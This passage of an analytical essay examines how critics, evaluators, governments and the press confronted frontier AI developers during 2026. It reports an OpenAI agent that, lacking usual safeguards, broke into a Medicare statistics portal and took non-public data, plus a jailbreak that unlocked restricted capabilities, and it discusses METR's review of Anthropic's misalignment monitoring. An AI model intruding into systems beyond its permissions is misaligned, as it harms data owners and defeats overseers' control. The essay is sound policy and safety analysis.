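Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the signatories, addressed that defence the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted under his forum name, So8res (2026). He was not confident whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life if you expect to do it more safely than the competition. But he argued that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He also accused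 Amodei of evasion. Soares wrote that when the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked in September whether AI could really kill all humans, Amodei turned to the question of which company Coxon had been criticising.

Amodei could answer that he signed the July letter and publicly called for a slowdown. So the disagreement is partly about how much a company must do to slow a race before it may keep competing in it. Two people who knew everything about Anthropic could still disagree about that.

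According to Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, about 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November. More than 1,000 had signed by 24 November. The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Hendrycks said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

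About half of the 92 people listed on the website at the launch were professors, eleven of them emeritus. An emeritus professor of mathematics has almost nothing to lose by criticising Anthropic, so for many signatories this barely counts as confrontation. That fits the theory that the people with least to lose will speak first, but it would also fit if the organisers simply wanted famous names. A few signatories may have had something to gain, because they run their own AI companies. Hendrycks had advised xAI and defended it over Grok 4.

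Investors seem to have been unmoved. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion, and the Associated Press reported that its shares closed the first day 17% above the offer price. By the time the statement appeared, most large investors had probably already decided whether to buy.

### Why some groups did not sign

Hendrycks said that some groups agreed with the statement privately but would not sign, because they feared for their relationships or their funding. He named no group, and he gave no example of a donor who had withdrawn money. If he is right, these groups stood to benefit from other people's public confrontation without taking the risks themselves.

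The list of early signatories offers weak support. It included people from the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI and ControlAI, which campaign against the race to build more powerful AI. None of the 92 gave an affiliation with METR, Apollo Research or Redwood Research, which test frontier models or study how to control them and have all worked with developers. Some staff at these three groups may have signed later. But evaluators have a reason to stay out of campaigns even if no donor would punish them, because an auditor who has publicly called a company reckless will find it harder to persuade anyone that the next audit is impartial.

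Other groups may have disagreed with the statement. It combines at least five claims, and a signatory has to accept them all. If 80% of people in the field accept each claim, and their views on the claims are independent, only about 33% will accept all five. Their views are surely related, so the true share would be higher, but plenty of people could still accept that Anthropic weakened its pledges and reject the charge that it is trying to amass power. Three weeks before the statement, Mowshowitz wrote that a company can be the best of the available alternatives and still fall short of what the moment requires. Someone with that view might not want to single out Anthropic just before its share sale, or to sign beside Verdon. Others may never have received an invitation, or may have thought that private pressure works better.

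Hendrycks's evidence, as far as he has described it, is what people told him in private. Kuran's theory of preference falsification is a reason to take such remarks seriously, but people also misstate their views in private, especially to someone who has just asked them for a favour. "We agree, but our funders would be upset" is a polite way to turn down a colleague. Hendrycks also had a motive to believe it, because it implied that his statement had more support than the signatures showed.

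The lack of a known case of withdrawn funding is weak evidence against him, because donors wouldn't have to carry out the threat if groups were frightened enough to keep quiet. It would help to know whether groups that rely on Anthropic's investors or staff signed less often than groups with other sources of money. Even that comparison would be inconclusive, because donors tend to choose groups that already agree with them. The best evidence would be non-signers' explanations, collected anonymously by someone who had not asked them to sign, but nobody seems to have published any.

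### The campaign against safety advocates

Outsiders who criticise a company also risk attacks from people with no connection to it. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, many accounts on X began to attack people who warn about AI. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Johnston used AI tools to help him search for keywords, collect more than 10,000 posts, identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks, and sort their posts into nine lines of attack. In one, accounts called effective altruism, a charitable movement that has funded much AI safety work, a "doomer cult". In others, they tied AI safety to the "woke left" or attacked METR. All nine lines of attack existed before Coxon's resignation and spiked straight after it.

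Johnston concluded that an overlapping network of accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives had produced much of the material. He named the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, among others. Innovation Council Action had Sacks's approval and planned to spend over $100 million on Republicans in the midterm elections, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. The White House also reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

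His data support a narrower claim than coordination. He chose accounts that were making the attacks, so he can show which of them posted most, but not how much of the public's hostility they caused. Even without a plan, one would expect a spike after the resignation, because Coxon's thread had many people talking about AI. To show coordination, he would need evidence of payments, shared instructions, or accounts with industry ties regularly introducing arguments that others then copied. Johnston noted that some of the heaviest posters had no known industry ties and that a few were on the left. He also acknowledged that safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism too.

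Johnston has a large stake in the answer. He runs a group that OpenAI subpoenaed and whose work the attacks would discredit, and two months later he signed the MisAnthropic Statement. These are reasons to check his classification of the posts, but many of the ties he describes, such as who works for which political group, are easy to verify.

The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared AI safety groups to what the foundation calls the censorship industry, "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts". It described METR as Anthropic's favoured evaluator, objected that METR's chief executive had advocated open borders, and pointed out that METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its funding from the American government. The chief executive's opinions on migration have no bearing on how well METR tests models. But the foundation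 was writing about proposals to make companies accept outside evaluators, and evaluators who would gain money and influence from such a rule have an interest in it.

METR had not accused any company when these attacks began. Johnston thought that Amodei's essay calling for slower progress had probably drawn attention to METR. Outside groups may therefore face hostility just for working with a developer that has political enemies, even if they avoid confrontation themselves.

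### Criticism with the developer's cooperation

On 20 October 2026, a month after the foundation's attack, METR published criticism of Anthropic, the company that was supposed to favour it. Anthropic had reported that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR examined this claim in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

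METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mostly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. Models keep becoming more capable, so a risk that is low because of their limits won't stay low. METR judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

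By cooperating with Anthropic, METR got evidence that no campaigner could have obtained. Anthropic showed it examples missing from the public version of the report, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers learned that a problem existed but couldn't inspect the examples or judge how serious they were. They had to trust METR, which needs Anthropic's goodwill to get the same access next time. METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models.

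The review is some evidence that METR deserves that trust. A reviewer that mainly wanted to please Anthropic could have endorsed the low rating and left out the weak monitoring. The review's conclusions were also far more precise than those of the MisAnthropic Statement, and Anthropic could respond to them by fixing something. But most of the signatories objected to Anthropic building such models at all, and METR did not have to decide whether it should, because it was invited to review a risk report.

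Anthropic also chose to give METR access. A developer that knows its precautions are poor can decline to invite anyone, leaving outsiders with only its public documents and released models. Those documents can be limited, and xAI, for example, launched Grok 4 without a system card. Unless someone has the power to make every developer accept outside review, the companies that most need it are therefore the least likely to get it.

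## The view that confrontation is the government's job

A government can require a developer to accept outside review, while METR and other invited evaluators have to ask for it. Government lawyers can demand the internal messages and test results needed to prove recklessness. A regulator can also fine a company or take its product off the market, and the company can't dismiss the regulator for doing so.

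Each taxpayer would contribute very little. An agency that supervised frontier developers on a budget of $200 million a year would take about $1.25 per American income tax return, given roughly 160 million returns, whereas one employee who made an accusation alone might lose $100,000. Taxes also deal with second-order free riding, because tax authorities can penalise anyone who refuses to pay. The punishment fund in Perc's simulations had to do the same. A careful developer has to contribute even if it would never have criticised a competitor.

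The argument assumes that officials can tell when a developer is being reckless and that they want to act. It also applies only within a single country, since no world government collects taxes to police AI.

### Why governments wait for one another

Suppose that confronting a reckless developer would spare the world $10 billion in expected damage, but the government that did it would lose $1 billion in investment and trade. If countries benefited in proportion to the size of their economies, one with 2% of the world economy would gain only $200 million, so it would do better to wait for another country to act. The United States, with about a quarter of the world economy, would gain $2.5 billion and come out ahead, as Olson's theory of large group members predicts. But most of the leading developers are American, so the United States also has the most to lose. If its loss were $3 billion,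 it would wait too. A similar worry has already affected US policy. In May 2026, President Trump delayed an executive order on voluntary reporting of advanced AI releases because he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

Other states and countries benefit from the safety whether or not they help to produce it. When California makes a developer publish its safety plans, people in Texas and Japan can read them too.

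Governments that act first can come under pressure, and the clearest examples concern technology companies in general. In June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. That August he threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American firms. In December the European Commission fined X, the social network owned by xAI, €120 million for breaking rules on online platforms. Later that month American trade officials threatened to restrict European service companies, and the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed those rules, from entering the United States.

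American states have faced pressure over AI itself. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told officials to look for federal broadband money they could withhold from those states. xAI sued California the same month over a law that makes developers describe their training data. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's legislators that it opposed a bill on safety plans for frontier models, and the bill did not pass. Leading the Future, the political group that Brockman backs, made its first target the New York legislator who had sponsored his state's AI safety bill.

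These examples show that acting first hurts governments, but they are weaker evidence that the harm stops governments from acting. Canada gave way, but Utah's bill might have failed even without Washington's opposition. The Commission did not cancel X's fine. New York's governor signed the state's AI safety law about a week after Trump's order, though with much smaller penalties than the legislature had first approved.

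### What three laws allow

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all require the largest developers to publish or document how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents. They give officials very different powers to punish a developer that doesn't comply.

| Law | Who enforces it | Deadline for reporting an incident | Highest penalty | When it applies |
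|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | From January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York's attorney general, with a new office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

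The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Neither state law includes a power to take a model off the market.

For a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation equals about 13 minutes of sales. The European maximum would be $1.2 billion. Suppose a precaution costs the developer $20 million and regulators have a 5% chance of catching and fully punishing a firm that skips it. The expected European fine is $60 million, so taking the precaution is cheaper. The expected Californian fine for one violation is $50,000, and even a certain fine would cost less than the precaution unless prosecutors proved more than twenty violations. A state lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and force the company to hand over documents, which a large developer might fear more than the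 fine.

No regulator appears to have fined a frontier developer under any of these laws by early December 2026. New York could not have done so, and the Commission had been able to impose fines for only four months. California had been able to act since January, and The Midas Project gave it a specific allegation against OpenAI in February, but the state has not publicly accused the company of a violation. California's law also did not cover the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI's most serious known incident at the time, so the attorney general could not enforce it in that case.

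Officials can sometimes use a company's other plans as leverage. State officials questioned Anthropic before its public offering in November 2026, at a time when a misleading statement about its risks could have led to claims from investors as well as regulators.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The most forceful government action against a frontier developer in 2026 relied on export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, rather than on an AI safety law. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used them to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so it disabled both models for everyone within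 hours.

Ten days earlier, Trump had signed the delayed executive order, which set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, pointed out that the order explicitly disclaimed mandatory licensing.

Commerce reportedly acted after Amazon told the administration about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that gave access to Mythos 5's capabilities. The White House worried that China could use it, according to the risk analysts RANE (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also builds its own models, which gives it a reason to compete with Anthropic. If the report is right, Amazon achieved more with a private warning than any public critic had, and it did not have to accuse anyone openly.

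The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the risk was serious. An administration official told Axios that the government had asked Anthropic to pause the release and the company had declined, according to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026). On that account, Anthropic knew about the concern and went ahead, but it denied that the risk was unjustifiable.

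In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government had described, only verbally, a narrow jailbreak that essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that testers, including the government's own, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would halt almost every new release. Outsiders couldn't judge who was right because neither side had published the report behind the order.

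Commerce's legal argument was also unusual. Commerce often sends companies private letters requiring a licence for particular exports, such as chips bound for China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this letter unprecedented. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from its code or its weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

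Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the legal difficulty with Lutnick's ban. One regulation he cited concerns military intelligence in a list of countries that includes Russia and China, but he applied the ban to all foreigners. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer and never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and had explained in 2016 that potential access alone was not a release.

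The government's best reply is that a foreign lab could ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign labs of doing this. But software buyers can also, with difficulty, work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the rules on releases to foreigners within the country still exclude finished programs. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on these grounds.

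About two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, Tech Policy Press reported. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that both models were back by 1 July. Within three weeks, the government had forced a leading developer to withdraw its best products worldwide and then relented, without publicly showing that the company had been reckless.

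Acting alone may also have harmed the United States. A technology industry source told Axios that foreign customers would hesitate to commit to American AI if Washington could switch it off (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). The source had an obvious interest in discouraging such government orders, but a foreign hospital that had built its systems on Fable would probably have shared the concern.

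### Australia and the Medicare portal

Australia had far less power over OpenAI, and at first it didn't know there was anything to confront. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, OpenAI had an internal AI agent researching medical spending without the usual safeguards. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government body, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, but the government said the agent had not accessed personal information.

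Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. It told Australia on 10 September by emailing an inbox that the public uses to report security flaws. Staff first saw the email the next afternoon and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email arrived.

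Australia waited 83 days to hear from OpenAI. For up to 54 of those days, the company may not have known what its agent had done. Its security team did know for the last 29, and that part of the delay is harder to excuse. The government's own nine-day delay was partly an accident of where the email went, but it also suggests that officials would have struggled with a more urgent warning.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September after a call with Altman. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that an inquiry would examine possible criminal charges, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). The inquiry would also cover why Australia's security agencies had not detected the intrusion themselves. Four days later, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its response.

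On 10 November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that hid incidents or refused independent checks. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. The government also accepted a recommendation to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said nobody should be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". Under such an offence, prosecutors might not have to prove what a developer knew, which would make it closer to negligence than to recklessness.

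These are plans for 2027, and Australia has reasons to soften them. In its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the prime minister's department (PM&C) called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and recommended considering mandatory reporting with deadlines. It also advised the government to keep encouraging frontier developers to set up research and training in Australia, because this would increase the government's leverage over them. That may be right, since a regulator can more easily punish a company with staff and buildings in the country, but such a company also has leverage over the government because it can withdraw jobs and investment. The breach had already brought more scrutiny of data centre approvals and of technology relations with the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI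 bot breaches health system* (2026).

Both governments depended on a company to tell them about the problem. Commerce reportedly learned of the jailbreak from Amazon, and Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI. The power to compel evidence is of little use to officials who don't know what to ask for. This is one reason SB 53 and similar laws combine incident reports with whistleblower protections.

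### Why regulators may leave the checking to journalists

Officials can also free-ride on the press. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models this with four kinds of player: users, developers, regulators and commentators, who represent journalists and other opinion leaders. Developers choose whether to invest in safety, and regulators choose whether to invest in proper checks. Users either follow a commentator's advice on whether to adopt a product or never adopt it. Players tend to copy others in the same role who are doing better.

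A commentator can investigate at a cost of c and give correct advice, or guess and be wrong with probability p. Correct advice improves the commentator's reputation by b, and wrong advice damages it by w. When users are listening, investigating earns b − c and guessing earns (1 − p)b − pw on average, so investigating is better when p(b + w) is greater than c. If guesses are wrong half the time, the reputation at stake, b + w, must exceed twice the cost of investigating. Secretive developers raise that cost, which makes guessing more attractive.

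The effect on regulators depends on whom the commentators investigate. In the model, a regulator gains 4 when users adopt a product, for example through taxes on sales, and loses 0.5 when it checks properly. It gains another 1 for catching an unsafe developer. The table shows its payoff when commentators investigate and users follow their advice.

| What commentators investigate | Developer's product | Regulator checks | Regulator doesn't check |
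|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Safe | 3.5 | 4 |
| The developer | Unsafe | −0.5 | 0 |
| The regulator | Safe | 3.5 | 0 |
| The regulator | Unsafe | 4.5 | 0 |

If commentators reliably expose unsafe developers, users avoid the bad products without the regulator's help. Checking developers then lowers the regulator's payoff by 0.5 and gains it nothing, so regulators stop checking. If commentators investigate the regulator instead, users adopt products only when the regulator is doing its job, which makes checking worthwhile. Developers then behave well, because safety lowers their payoff by 0.5 and punishment lowers it by 1.5. Checking stops being worthwhile if it lowers the regulator's payoff by more than the 4 it gains from adoption.

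Balabanova and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the four roles. Contrary to the theory, the models playing regulators mostly declined to check, even when commentators were investigating them. This result is better evidence about those two models than about real officials.

The assumption that regulators care mainly about adoption is doubtful, because officials also fear blame for a disaster and press coverage often pushes them to act. Australia's government promised a new regulator after the Medicare breach made headlines, which is the opposite of what the model predicts. But the danger it describes is plausible, since a minister with a small budget may see no need to hire inspectors while journalists and watchdogs seem to be finding the problems.

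*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, tests whether the press can keep AI development safe without a regulator. In its model, users can trust every product, trust none, follow a free outlet that guesses at random, or pay for a good outlet that is right with probability q. If all users follow the good outlet, a safe developer sells to a fraction q of them and an unsafe one to 1 − q. Safety is therefore more profitable when (2q − 1) times the value of a sale exceeds the cost of safety. With a sale worth 0.4 and safety costing 0.1, the outlet has to be right more than 62.5% of the time.

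However, good reporting reduces demand for itself, because once most products are safe, users save money by trusting everything without paying for the news. Developers then cut their precautions, unsafe products spread, and users start paying for good reporting again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting points, and 38.6% of them ended with every developer unsafe and no user willing to adopt anything. When they let players try new strategies at random, simulated populations could escape that state.

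Both models cover only harm to a product's own users, who can protect themselves by not using it. A catastrophe would also kill people who had never used the product, and Australia's health department could not have avoided the breach by cancelling a ChatGPT subscription. For risks like these, press exposure changes a developer's behaviour only if customers care about other people's safety or someone with legal power responds. This is a better argument for government action than the claim that officials are wiser than journalists.

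### Political motives and favoured firms

Officials may confront a developer because they dislike it, or leave one alone because they need it. Germany's financial regulator sided with the payments company Wirecard against journalists who were exposing it. American officials have reason to do either with AI companies, since OpenAI's president and Anthropic have funded opposing political groups.

The June order against Anthropic immediately raised suspicions about the government's motives. The Department of War had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling it out. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the order arbitrary and said it was hard to tell whether it was a safety measure or an attempt to crush a company that the administration disliked. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5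 could do what the jailbreak had unlocked, Commerce restricted Anthropic for a capability that its main competitor was openly selling.

Two weeks later, though, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organisations. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the administration pressured it to do so. This counts against the idea that officials were only pursuing a grudge against Anthropic. Still, OpenAI limited a launch, while Anthropic had to recall models already in use. That difference could reflect favouritism or Anthropic's reported refusal to pause when asked. A White House official denied that the government approves releases at all, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

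Anthropic proposes a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical evidence. A company could then appeal, and outsiders could compare how officials treated different firms. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that any such power will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. It prefers that labs voluntarily share new models with government testers a few weeks before release. That would work for cooperative developers, but a reckless one could refuse to share its models or ignore the test results.

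The administration's actual system had the drawbacks of both. Developers had good reason to treat it as compulsory after June, but Conner found in October that the government had still not published the framework. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, so they could not check whether officials applied it equally to Anthropic and its rivals.

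## The view that private pressure works better, and how well public criticism works

If Amazon did prompt the June order against Anthropic, it did so through a private warning. People who favour private pressure think most critics should work this way. They want a worried employee, evaluator or rival to go first to the developer or an official, and to keep the dispute out of the newspapers.

One argument for private pressure is that public accusations can make companies more defensive. An executive who is warned privately can fix the fault and thank the person who found it. After a public accusation, the same fix looks like an admission that plaintiffs and investors could use in court, so lawyers will probably advise the company to deny everything. Some companies go further, as OpenAI did when it subpoenaed its nonprofit critics.

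Critics may also lose access. METR learned about weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring because Anthropic showed it unpublished examples. If METR had called Anthropic reckless the month before, Anthropic might not have shared them. Accusations can make safety a partisan cause, as when political groups and White House accounts attacked safety advocates after Jacob Coxon's resignation. A legislator who would have accepted incident reporting as a routine technical rule may vote against it after coming to associate it with the other party.

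### Zarkesh's argument about trust

Rivals that want to slow down together have a further reason to avoid public attacks, because an accusation can reduce their trust in each other. Suppose two labs would each gain 10 if both slowed down. A lab that slows alone loses 15, because its rival overtakes it, and a lab that keeps racing gets 0 either way. If p is the chance that the other lab keeps its word, slowing down gains a lab 10p − 15(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 60%. Two labs that are each 65% sure the other will keep its word would slow down. An accusation that lowered their confidence to 55% would end the deal, even if neither lab had changed its plans.

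Shaya Zarkesh led an internal research infrastructure team at Anthropic. On 1 December 2026, about three months after resigning, he published *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, an open letter mainly about trust (Zarkesh, 2026). He argues that Anthropic justifies pushing AI forward by its distrust of whoever would otherwise lead, which gives it an incentive to think badly of its competitors, since a kinder view would make its own speed harder to defend. He says he had the same motive and did not see how strong it was until he left.

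His main example is OpenAI's decision on 22 November to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Labs guard these figures closely because they show how fast a company is improving. OpenAI suggested using them, alongside other tests, to set shared limits that no lab could pass without first showing it had adequate safeguards. Zarkesh called this "a true olive branch", since OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would do the same.

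Amodei gave the disclosure one approving sentence in an essay of about 4,000 words on 30 November, according to 新浪科技's *研究者离职后公开信爆火* (2026), a report by the technology desk of the Chinese portal Sina. He proposed a different limit, that a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic had begun with 14 days. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay the same day, and Zarkesh complained that it did not respond to Anthropic's proposals either. Zarkesh wanted Amodei and Altman to talk to each other, and admitted that he had been "far too cynical" about Altman, according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026).

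Zarkesh also wrote that Anthropic had sped up the race by advancing the frontier itself, helping Chinese developers (who can train their models on its models' answers), and pushing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself. He said its "dogmatic and hawkish" views of competitors and China had hampered cooperation, and he listed its abandoned promise to pause unilaterally among the safety policies that had given way to competition. But he gave it credit for its alignment research, letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and delaying its next big training run. Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to Faisal (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*.

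Zarkesh's letter argues well for trust but less well against public confrontation. It mostly describes distrust that grew among colleagues inside one company, and Anthropic had been fairly restrained towards OpenAI in public. Amodei, for example, had refused to treat the Hugging Face hack as one company's failure. More private conversation within Anthropic would not have helped if everyone there shared the same suspicion. Zarkesh says he changed his mind by talking to hundreds of people outside the company, and he then made his case in public.

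Anthropic has been much harsher towards Chinese labs, which it accused of running "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" to train cheaper models on Claude's answers. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) said that Anthropic's public stances had isolated it, but also reported that it had joined its rivals' employees in the July letter on pacing AI. The events of autumn 2026 also suggest that accusations don't reliably destroy cooperation, since Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed joint limits and OpenAI gave away secrets. They still had no agreement by early December, but fear of antitrust suits could explain that as well as mistrust could.

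Labs also need less trust in each other to slow down if somebody checks that they keep their promises. In the example above, suppose inspectors would catch a cheat early, so that a lab that slowed alone lost 5 instead of 15. Slowing down would then be worthwhile whenever p was above one third, and the accusation would no longer matter. Zarkesh replies that inspections will always leave ambiguities and judgement calls, so each lab must still believe that the others are trying to honour the spirit of the deal. That seems right, but it is a reason both to be polite and to design inspections that need as little goodwill as possible.

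### Plenty of accusations, few details

Another objection is that the public already hears more than enough accusations but lacks credible ones. In a single week of February 2026, at least four senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI left noisily, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). One of them, Mrinank Sharma, had led Anthropic's safeguards research team and warned in a letter that the world was "in peril". Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* made the same complaint about the "Right to Warn" letter of 2024. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) described dramatic resignations as "not uncommon" in the industry.

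If staff at every leading developer resign with the same warning, a regulator can't tell from it which developer is worst or what any of them should change. Readers may also stop paying attention to such warnings. Fewer accusations gave outsiders something to check, but those that did included the missing system card for Grok 4, the contracts that OpenAI gave departing staff, and The Midas Project's comparison of a new OpenAI model with the company's own framework.

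This objection is largely correct, but it doesn't contradict the claim that too few people confront developers. A resigning researcher who says that the industry is moving too fast risks little beyond the consequences of resigning. Someone who describes a particular test result may break a confidentiality agreement, reveal who they are and invite a defamation suit. The public benefits mostly from the details, but the accuser bears the added risk of supplying them, so free-rider theory predicts many vague warnings and few specific charges. The 2024 signatories said their confidentiality agreements were one reason they could not say more. Encouraging more people to speak would therefore do little good unless it also became safer for them to be specific.

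### When a regulator named offenders

The best evidence that specific public accusations work comes from American workplaces. Each year, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects fewer than 1% of the workplaces that it and its state counterparts oversee. In May 2009 its headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a penalty of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. OSHA sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. A month earlier, for example, it had fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275, and the local paper ran the story the same day.

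Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff as a natural experiment. An employer that OSHA fined $41,000 is probably much like one it fined $39,000, but OSHA was likely to issue a press release only about the first. Employers could not easily keep their fines below the cutoff, because OSHA never announced it. Johnson then looked at what inspectors later found at other workplaces in the same industry and area.

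Inspectors found 73% fewer violations at similar workplaces within about three miles of a publicised offender, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). Serious accidents fell too. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. That estimate depends heavily on the method of calculation. In an earlier draft, Johnson (2017) put the number of inspections at "at least 40", although the 73% figure was the same.

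The comparison is relevant to private pressure because OSHA also inspected and fined the employers just below the cutoff, but didn't tell the newspapers. An unpublicized fine may reform the firm that pays it, but other firms can't learn from a penalty they never hear about. Anyone who settles a complaint with a developer in private gives up that effect on other firms.

Public criticism will probably have less effect in AI than it had in Johnson's study. The accuser there was a government agency that had already proved its case, had little to fear from retaliation and could inspect nearby employers next. Those employers could look up which rules to follow. Frontier AI also has far fewer firms to influence. Johnson (2022) reported that workplaces within 50 km improved about 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected each of them, so the estimate that one press release equalled 210 inspections implies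 about 280 workplaces. If a charge against one AI developer had the same effect on four rivals, it would equal only three inspections, though that would still be valuable where nobody has the power to inspect.

Johnson found that employers improved where unions were strong and not where they were weak, which suggests that they feared what their own workers would do with the news. Areas with strong unions differ in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the cutoff. Few AI researchers belong to a union, but a good one can find another job in days, and Amodei says rival developers notice when recruits turn them down over safety. A developer may therefore care more about an accusation its researchers believe than about one that only alarms the public.

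### Three editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has been criticising AI developers in a standard format for long enough to show a trend. Its reviewers read evidence on each firm and grade the firm in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. The institute averages these grades into a score between 0 and 4.3. The table compares the July 2025 edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) with the editions of December 2025 and July 2026.

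| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C−) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
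| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 (F) |
| Average of the seven firms in all three editions | 1.40 | 1.64 | 1.47 |

Scores rose in the second half of 2025, then fell most of the way back. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta ended the year with higher scores than they began with, Anthropic's hardly changed, and xAI's fell by about half. DeepSeek and Z.ai account for about two-thirds of the rise in December, when reviewers gave Chinese firms credit for practices that Chinese law requires. Some of that gain may reflect what the reviewers knew about China rather than anything the two firms did.

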